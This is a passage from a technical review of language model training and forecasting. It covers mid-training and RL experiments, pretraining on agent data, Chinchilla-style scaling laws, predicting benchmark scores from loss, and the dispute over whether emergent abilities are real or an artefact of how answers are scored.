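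Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled every training stage, but only in very small models. They trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems as long as those in pretraining, much as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. These gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or much too hard. This supports Yuan and colleagues' explanation of the limit Yue and colleagues found.

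Zhang and colleagues also tested whether skill at solving problems in one context, such as animals in a zoo, would transfer to another, such as teachers in a school. Half of the RL problems used the second context. When that context made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, RL failed to transfer the skill. When it made up 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that context had needed only two. The model seems to have needed some exposure to the new words in pretraining before RL could connect them to the skills it had already learned.

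A final comparison kept total compute fixed. Using some of it for mid-training on problems similar to those in RL gave results 10.8% better on the hardest problems than using it all for RL. This is plausible, since the model can learn from mid-training without first solving the problems itself.

### Agent data before post-training

Su and colleagues trained AgentFounder on about 200 billion tokens of agent and reasoning data with a context of 32,000 tokens, then on about 100 billion with a context of 128,000. Some of the data came from old trajectories, including ones that earlier post-training had discarded. At each step of these trajectories, a language model added other actions the agent could have taken. The chosen action and its result followed, and the text ended with the outcome of the whole run.

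To test the effect of the extra training, the researchers fine-tuned AgentFounder's base model and the original Qwen3 30B base model on each of three datasets. AgentFounder scored higher by 4.5, 11.3 and 14.3 percentage points on BrowseComp, which tests web research, and by 5.8, 1.0 and 2.9 points on GAIA, which tests general assistants. The GAIA test had 103 questions, so the 1.0-point difference is one question.

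The original Qwen3 model received no extra pretraining, so the comparison controls for neither data nor compute. The experiment can't show whether agent data worked better than another 300 billion tokens of good general text would have. Average pass@3 rose by 8 points over 315 billion tokens, and nearly half of that gain (3.8 points) came within the first 15 billion.

Sun, Li and Cheng (2026), in *SPT*, made a fairer comparison with far less data. They used "skills", which are packages of written instructions that tell an agent how to do a type of task, often with scripts and reference files. They collected 38,040 public packages, or 348 million tokens. Other copies of the same base models trained on an equal number of tokens of general text or agent trajectories. All of them then received the same fine-tuning on tool requests. The table gives average scores on four tests of tool use:

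| Base model | No mid-training | General text | Trajectories | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeCo 1.6B | 13.9 | 18.2 | 20.6 | 25.4 |
| Instella 3B | 21.4 | 25.8 | 28.5 | 38.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 28.5 | 33.3 | 44.1 | 53.5 |

General text helped, so some of the improvement over no mid-training came from extra training of any kind. But training on skills and trajectories helped more with the same number of tokens. This makes it more likely that trajectories caused at least part of the improvement in Qin and colleagues' own model, where the context length had changed at the same time. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

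The advantage of skills over trajectories is less certain. About 44% of the trajectory data came from household and similar simulated tasks, while the tests mostly involved choosing and calling software tools. Trajectories from tasks more like the tests might have done better. Sun and colleagues also didn't test long interactive runs, where a model has to react to unexpected results. Records of real runs might be more useful for that than instructions.

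Two further experiments showed that the mix of training data and the order of the files also mattered. In the first, which used the smallest model and different fine-tuning data, training on a mixture of 30% skills and 70% general text gave a score of 38.6, compared with 22.1 for skills alone and 15.6 for general text alone. In the second, as with the biographies, the arrangement of the same information affected the result. Placing each supporting file right after the instruction that mentioned it gave a score of 22.1, compared with 16.1 when the files were in random order.

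The benefit also remained after RL. In a model with 360 million parameters, the average score on tool use after fine-tuning and RL was 5.0 without mid-training, 7.3 with mid-training on general text and 11.9 with mid-training on skills data. The RL problems covered mathematics and instruction-following, not tool use. All three scores were very low.

### From small experiments to large models

When two copies of a model differ only in their training text, any reliable difference between them must come from the text. Comparing Qwen with Llama gives much weaker evidence, because they differ in many other ways too. It is still hard to tell which property of the text mattered. Skills and trajectories, for example, differ in subject, style and source, as well as in whether they describe a general method or a single run.

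Larger models may also respond differently. When Aryabumi and colleagues repeated some of their tests with 2.8 billion parameters, the same mixtures performed best, but the trade-off between coding and language tasks grew. According to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, the team could not afford to test very large models but expected their findings to hold. Later work by Zhao and colleagues supports the team's finding that code competes with knowledge, but not the broader claim that code itself improves reasoning.

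The length of pretraining can matter as well as its content. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compared versions of OLMo 1B after the same instruction tuning. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues argue that long pretraining makes a model's parameters more sensitive to later changes, so fine-tuning does more damage. Shen and colleagues had found that longer pretraining improved the results of RL, but they pretrained their 1-billion-parameter language model on at most 200 billion tokens, far fewer than the number at which this problem appeared.

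The exact amounts in small experiments are the hardest results to apply elsewhere. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 1% of the pretraining data was 100 million tokens. A developer with a 10-trillion-token corpus would need 100 billion tokens in the new context if the percentage matters, but only 100 million, or 0.001% of the corpus, if the absolute amount matters. These estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and the results fit both because the experiment used only one size of corpus.

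## Scaling studies that predict benchmark scores from pretraining loss

The standard way to predict a large model's performance before training it is to train several small models and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to their results. Scaling laws predict pretraining loss fairly well. It is much less clear how well they predict performance on downstream tasks, the tasks people use to judge a model.

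### Laws for pretraining loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell as a power law when they increased model size, data or computing. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's width and depth had little effect on loss within a wide range.

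Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size faster than data. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that the best model size for a given amount of compute grew with compute to the power of 0.73, and the best amount of data with compute to the power of 0.27. A developer with ten times as much compute would therefore make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. This advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

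*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from Google's laboratory DeepMind, reached a different conclusion. The researchers trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so that tenfold compute makes each about 3.2 times larger. They used this result to train a model called Chinchilla, and their formula became the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

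N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from their training runs.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to models trained on C4, a collection of web pages. Its estimates were about 1.87 for E, 521 for A, 1,488 for B and 0.353 for both exponents. With these values, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a loss of 1.869 + 0.349 + 0.347 = 2.565. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes about 100 times as much compute and lowers the loss to 1.869 + 0.155 + 0.154 = 2.178. In this fit, the loss for a given amount of compute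 is lowest when the last two terms are equal, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

Predictions of loss can also be wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula described the original runs well when fitted to all of them. When the researchers fitted it only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones got worse as the gap in compute between the two grew.

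### From loss to benchmark scores

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known forecast that OpenAI made for GPT-4 in 2023. The company fitted a power law to smaller models and predicted GPT-4's performance on the HumanEval programming problems using about 1,000 times less compute. It took the logarithm of the success rate on each problem and predicted the average. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%, so early progress on hard problems is easier to see. The overall trend was smooth, but success on some individual problems didn't rise steadily with scale.

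A more common method predicts scores in two steps. A formula first predicts loss from compute, and then an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid converts the loss into accuracy. The curve is flat at one end because weak models guess at random, and at the other because no model can score above 100%.

Suppose a developer has two small models, trained with 10²⁰ and 10²² arithmetic operations, and tests them on multiple-choice questions with four options. Their losses on the correct answers are 1.4 and 1.0. The developer assumes that loss can't fall below 0.6 and that every hundredfold increase in compute halves the remaining distance to that floor. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations should then have a loss of 0.8. Suppose the curve for converting loss into accuracy is

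accuracy = 25% + 75% / (1 + e^(10·(L − 0.8)))

This gives 34% for the larger of the two small models and 62.5% for the planned one.

Another loss curve fits the same two models exactly. If the floor is 0.4 and each hundredfold increase in compute removes 40% of the remaining distance to it, the predicted loss is 0.76 and the predicted accuracy is about 70%. If this curve is correct, the developer's loss estimate was about 5% too high, but the accuracy estimate was about 11% too low. Near the top of the accuracy curve, the same 5% error in loss would change accuracy by less than a percentage point. Errors grow most in the steep middle, where accuracy improves fastest. Real studies use more than two models, but several curves can still fit noisy results about equally well.

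#### A ladder of small models

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this method on two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They first trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

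They applied the Chinchilla formula to a task loss, which measures how well a model predicts the correct answer to a question. They then fitted a sigmoid to about 1,400 saved versions of the small models. The table compares some of their predictions with the actual scores, in per cent. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, and the two ARC tests contain school science questions.

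| Test | 7B, predicted | 7B, actual | 13B, predicted | 13B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The predictions were within about 2 points on four of the eight tests, and the average error on the other four was 6.9 points. These are good results for such a long extrapolation. The 7-billion-parameter model used about 80 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive model in the ladder, and the 13-billion-parameter model used about 200 times as much.

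On ARC-Easy, the predicted losses were 13% and 16% too high for the two models. Even with the true losses, the sigmoid would have given accuracies 4.5% and 6.0% too low. Together, these errors made the final accuracy predictions 8 and 10 points too low.

Bhagia and colleagues found that the sigmoid's accuracy predictions tended to be worse for tasks whose loss fluctuated a lot near the end of training the largest ladder model. Predictions also got worse with a smaller ladder, and the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12% when they cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's.

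Scores on these tests were easier to predict than performance in most uses of a language model. The models didn't have to write anything, because the scoring program counted the option with the lowest loss per byte as the model's answer. In the more common format, where the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter, models show no useful ability until they have several billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues also left out two tests on which the small models didn't improve steadily.

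### How often scores follow a trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They looked for cases where accuracy closely followed this formula, in which x is the loss on a validation set (text kept out of training):

y = a · e^(c·x) + b

Only 18 tasks (39%) fitted it well. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, had no clear trend, were very noisy, or rose suddenly.

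The choice of validation text could also change which training data looked better. When loss was measured on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another text collection, followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When loss was measured on program code, the C4 models seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training set looked better.

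Differences in test design had similar effects. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell as models grew in one project but followed a clean trend in another. The projects used different numbers of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

The 39% figure depends on the definition of predictable scaling. Lourie and colleagues counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but Bhagia and colleagues deliberately fitted S-shaped curves. Lourie and colleagues also used data from only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods might make scaling more predictable.

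#### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, were more optimistic. They trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Instead of predicting loss first, they fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

On multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that random guessing counted as zero. If α is about 0.15, a hundredfold increase in compute halves −log Q, so a model whose score Q starts at 25% would reach 50%, 71% and 84% with successive hundredfold increases. The resulting curve is S-shaped and has only two values to estimate.

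The researchers fitted the direct law to the smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its average relative error across benchmarks was 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. In a separate table of results for each benchmark, the direct law's average error was 4.7%, with errors of 9.7% on the mathematics problems in GSM8K and 13.4% on a harder programming test. The direct law's error may therefore be larger than 2.0%, particularly on tasks where models have to write a solution.

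This comparison doesn't settle which method is better. Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy in one step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this did worse on four tests and better on the other four. They estimated seven values from 16 models, while Krajewski and colleagues estimated two values from many more models. Bhagia and colleagues also extrapolated much further. A simple law fitted to plenty of data may work better when extrapolating a short distance, but the results don't show how well it would work over a hundredfold gap.

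Krajewski and colleagues also extended the law to repeated attempts, using k for the number of attempts:

log(−log Q) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on training compute. On HumanEval, models trained with more compute gained more from extra attempts by this measure. The average error was 7.9% on results left out of the fit.

#### How both results can hold

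The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. For their main law, Krajewski and colleagues held fixed the data mixture, the ratio of tokens to parameters and the training method. They used well-known benchmarks and fitted the law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues examined many more tasks and compared models across different data and test designs, without excluding models that scored near chance.

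Krajewski and colleagues also found that predictions became reliable only above some amount of compute, which differed by task. When they trained models on C4 alone, the law still fitted eight tasks, but the models did no better than chance at code and mathematics. A forecast that works for the next model in a series can therefore fail if the developer changes the training data. It can also fail if the small models haven't begun to succeed at the task, a problem central to the dispute over sudden jumps in ability.

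### When equal loss means equal ability

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which changes in training alter the relation between loss on ordinary text and loss on a task. They compared over 6,000 saved versions of models and fitted curves of this form:

L_task ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

The two E terms are the lowest losses a model could reach with that training data, and K and κ describe the curve relating loss on the text to loss on the task. If two models lie on the same curve, equal loss on the text means equal loss on the task.

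Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot, and changing the tokenizer moved it moderately. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different network design, had little effect. Model size, context length and the settings of the training algorithm had almost none. The researchers' own models had at most 420 million parameters, but the study also included larger released models.

These curves describe task loss, which can improve well before accuracy does. Mamba never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, yet its task loss followed the curve closely. A developer therefore can't tell from a good fit when the model will start answering correctly.

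*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, some trained several times on the same data and others on paraphrases of it. On each task, all the models fell on a single curve relating validation loss to performance. Repeating or paraphrasing the data doesn't seem to have changed this relation, although a larger change to the data, such as adding much more code, might.

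Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same design and data sources, but mixed those sources in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers also found released models with similar losses but different benchmark scores.

Equal loss is good evidence of equal ability only when models are trained on the same or nearly the same data. This agrees with the experiments on invented biographies, in which the wording of the text determined whether a model could use the facts it had memorised. Shen and colleagues' joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning may also not hold across different kinds of training data, since all of their chess models learned from the same kind of games.

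#### Choosing a model to fine-tune

Developers want to know which base model will do best after fine-tuning. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) tested whether measurements from pretraining could predict which of two models would do better after supervised fine-tuning on a range of tasks. It used 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed in their data, training objective and other respects.

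Perplexity was a misleading guide in this study. Loss tracks scores well in studies that compare models of many sizes, because a much larger model usually has a lower loss and does better on most tasks. Among models of one size, the differences in loss are probably smaller, and they come partly from changes in the data and objective, which can break the link between loss and ability. The study's new measures cut the relative error rate by more than half, so they captured useful information from pretraining that perplexity missed.

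### Predictors that use more than average loss

#### Early results from the same run

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast how a language model's scores will change during training. The network uses the model's accuracies so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. They trained the network on 144 earlier runs, each with results on 66 tasks.

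After the first 20% of a new run, the predictor forecast the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard sigmoid had an error of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss. The predictor also ranked the final results of two runs correctly 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoid.

Roughly 90% of the improvement came from using a neural network and the earlier accuracies, and only about 10% came from the token probabilities, so this is weak evidence that averaging the loss was the main problem. The predictor also had an important advantage over the sigmoid because it was given the new model's early scores. A developer can therefore use the predictor to decide whether to stop a run, but not to forecast a large run before starting it. The researchers tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers.

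#### Predicting each step of a good solution

A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise good steps in a solution it is given. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this idea to predict performance on hard reasoning problems by measuring how well models predicted each token of complete solutions. Stronger language models wrote the solutions in these tests, but the method can also use solutions by human experts.

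The researchers calculated 80 statistics, such as how often the model's first choice matched the solution. Some of these statistics gave extra weight to rare tokens or to places where the model was uncertain. This weighting can reveal differences that an average hides, such as a single wrong digit that makes an answer incorrect but barely changes the loss.

For 18 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, a combination of these statistics had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on reasoning tests. The best single statistic had a correlation of 0.54, and loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of 0.36. The researchers chose the combination using different reasoning tests from the ones it was used to predict.

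The method also helped to choose training data. Using very small models, it correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model more than 85% of the time. Testing the small models directly on the benchmarks took about 10,000 times as much compute to predict this as accurately.

In a third test, Patel and colleagues used early results from Olmo 3 7B to predict its scores after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a prediction from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But one of the simpler methods did better on five of the ten benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, for example, the new method was off by 4.9 points and the prediction from loss by 0.1. Patel and colleagues didn't test agentic tasks.

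#### Reweighting tokens and adding hints

Ge and colleagues kept a single loss figure but weighted some tokens more than others. They learned the weights from the benchmark scores of more than 50 released models, using 550 text examples. Their predictions had a mean squared error of around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 points. Learning the weights from benchmark scores makes the measure more relevant, but it requires many existing models with known scores.

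*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that accounts for differences between individual questions. A model that starts to solve only the easiest questions has made progress, even if its overall score has barely changed.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) examines tasks that small models can't do. The researchers added varying amounts of help to each question and measured how accuracy changed with the amount of help and the model's size. Models that scored near zero without help improved smoothly as they received more, which let the researchers predict a larger model's accuracy. The approach seems promising for difficult tasks, but it assumes that help and scale affect accuracy in related ways, and developers would have to check this for each new kind of task.

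### Getting reliable results from very small models

Some failed predictions may come from badly trained small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are unusually sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They cite evidence that differences in tuning and in other choices, such as how to count parameters, explain why the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies led to such different advice.

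The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. They couldn't see a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but one became visible with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

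Models this small take little enough compute to tune extensively. If data grows in proportion to model size, one training run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million. But more tuning doesn't remove the uncertainty about the loss floor. When the researchers fitted scaling laws to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave widely varying estimates of the floor.

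This uncertainty affected a comparison of two transformer designs that differ in where they place their normalisation layers, which keep internal values in a stable range. The older design appeared likely to do better at very large scales when the researchers estimated a separate floor for each design, but the newer one remained better when they assumed a shared floor. They preferred the newer design partly because it did better at scales close to those measured and was easier to tune.

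The study assumes that models with equal loss have equal ability, which the researchers checked on a few tasks. They say this should hold even if the tokenizer changes, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that tokenizers had a moderate effect. Lourie and colleagues limit their method to comparing models trained on the same data. If the data change, a model with lower loss may not be more capable, even if the developer tunes the small models carefully.

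## The dispute over abilities that appear suddenly with scale

Scaling forecasts work best when small models have already started to succeed at a task. But on some tasks, every small model does no better than guessing, and then a larger one does well. If abilities really appear this way, developers can't tell from small models what the next large one will be able to do, which is a serious problem if the new ability is dangerous.

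Researchers have argued about sudden jumps in ability since 2022, and they often mix up three questions: whether scores rise sharply with scale, whether anyone could have predicted the rise from smaller models, and whether the network's internal workings change abruptly. The answers can differ, because a change can be abrupt and still predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature.

### The original claim

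*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict the ability. Scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance.

Arithmetic is the best-known case. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, the models that Wei and colleagues examined did no better than guessing when trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations, but did much better with 30 to 50 times as many.

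Another case is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed at it when given a single example in the prompt, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a similar design and about five times as much compute as the largest models that had failed.

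Wei and colleagues also applied the term to techniques. For example, prompting a model to write out its reasoning worked better than ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more.

### How all-or-nothing scoring produces jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has n tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the scoring program accepts only a perfect match. If errors are independent,

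share of exact matches = pⁿ

average number of wrong tokens = n · (1 − p)

The table shows what happens to a ten-token answer as a model improves:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Wrong tokens out of ten | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The addition results also look less dramatic when converted to per-digit accuracy. If every sum had a three-digit answer and errors were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that about 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits were right. Guessing would get 10% right, so even the smallest model had learned something.

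Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model with a true score of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on a 100-question test, so it will usually seem to lack the ability. Large gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. OpenAI offered GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters but nothing in between, so any gradual improvement between those sizes would look like a single step.

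Multiple-choice tests can also hide gradual progress. If a model gives the right option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 33%, it gets no credit. If a small amount of probability then shifts from the wrong option to the right one, it gets full credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, they found much smoother improvement with scale in the same outputs. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

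"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases were measured by exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps it examined disappeared when the paper replaced multiple-choice accuracy with a score based on the models' probabilities.

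Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose in networks that process images. The networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but the researchers counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a fixed cutoff. This scoring created a sudden "ability" that resembled the published ones.

### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei replied that people often want exact success. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei accepted that a smoother measure would be very useful if it could predict the exact score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Some later forecasts based on task loss have been fairly accurate, which weakens this part of his reply.

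*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. They could then use it to explain the jump, but it would be too late to predict it.

A smoother measure can also mislead. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 may have only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also argue that Schaeffer and colleagues set a very high bar for calling a result emergent in part of the BIG-Bench analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated a score by dividing the total range of results by the typical step between neighbouring models, and required it to exceed 100. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get a score of only 8.5.

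The strongest evidence that these sudden jumps are not purely an effect of scoring comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

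On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On MMLU, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and two Chinese tests of similar kinds, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The probability that models assigned to the correct option on MMLU showed the same threshold, although it is a continuous measure.

Du and colleagues also explain why another continuous measure, the Brier score, can seem to show earlier progress. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% scores

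(1 − 0.25)² + 3 · 0.25² = 0.75

A model that is certain of a wrong option scores 2. A model can therefore improve towards 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. Above the loss threshold, the models' Brier scores improved but were still no better than if they had given every option equal probability. Schaeffer and colleagues' LaMDA test relied on the Brier score, so some of the smooth progress they saw may also have come from models becoming less confident.

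Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition accounts for small models trained on a lot of good data, such as LLaMA 13B, which beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer. Scores rose gradually once loss fell below the threshold, but a forecast based only on the flat scores above it would still miss the rise.

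Berti and colleagues describe another threshold that doesn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. In a 2025 study, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies were too small a share of the mixture, models memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above a certain share or model size, models began to learn the facts, and the change was visible in the loss.

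A statistical study of thousands of released models found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. But combining many model families can hide jumps, because if each family improves suddenly at a different size, the average across families will still rise gradually.

### Seeing an ability early through fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for signs that an ability would emerge in models that still perform at chance. They fine-tuned saved versions of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, on the task they wanted to predict. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss, and so earlier in training, than models given only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data made success begin even earlier.

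They described each curve as flat up to a certain point and rising after it:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the ability appears, B is the score at chance level, and A is how fast the score rises after that. They then fitted how E changes with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

To predict when a model would succeed without fine-tuning, they extended this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

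The researchers used only versions of the 3-billion-parameter model to predict when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would begin to succeed. On four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. That margin may not be small in practice, because they estimate that reducing the loss by 0.15 from that of the largest Llama 2 model would require going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion.

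On MMLU and GSM8K, the method could make predictions about models trained with up to about four times as much compute as the models it was based on, but only about twice as much on the other two tests. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming score from models trained with about a thousandth of its compute, but those models could already solve some of the problems.

These results show that a model can score at chance on a task and still have learned something useful for it. They are also consistent with the elicitation account, since a few hundred examples were sometimes enough to make the ability visible. However, Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that is already there or speeds up its development. They also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

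### Identical training with different outcomes

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. They found that a sudden jump in ability can depend on which seed is used.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful networks rose gradually.

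Suppose networks that learn a task score 90% on it, those that fail to learn it score 0%, and the chance of learning it at four increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises fairly steadily, from 9% to 27%, 54% and 81%. But a developer who trains one network at each size sees only individual scores of 0% or 90%. About a third of the time, the four scores will be 0, 0, 90 and 90, which looks like a sudden jump at the third size. About a tenth of the time, they will be 0, 90, 0 and 90, and the ability will seem to vanish and return.

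The same thing happened with a language model. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the final layers of Qwen2.5 0.5B and trained 80 copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU data, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, some still failed at the format, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all scored around or above that level. Much of this jump therefore came from learning the format of a multiple-choice test rather than the subjects it covers.

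The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss on the answers, so all-or-nothing scoring hadn't created them. Loss on the training text showed no such split, and a developer watching only that loss would have seen nothing unusual.

These results partly support both sides. An individual model can either have the ability or lack it, but the probability of getting a model that has it may change smoothly with scale. In the addition experiment, networks with one or two layers never learned to handle longer numbers, so there was also a minimum size, though it was well below the size at which most networks succeeded. All of these results come from small or partly reset models, and nobody has trained a frontier model hundreds of times to check whether its abilities depend as much on chance.

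### What changes inside the network

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a curve of test scores, however sharp, can't show whether an ability is emergent. In physics, emergence means that a system can be described accurately in new and simpler terms. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows, without tracking each molecule.

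By this standard, researchers would have to find a simple internal mechanism that explains the model's behaviour without reference to its individual parameters. Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

- The parts form a new organisation as the system grows.
- The system changes abruptly, as in a phase transition.
- The system uses compressed internal representations.
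- It finds new basic elements from which it can build descriptions of the data.
- It applies what it learned on one task to different ones.

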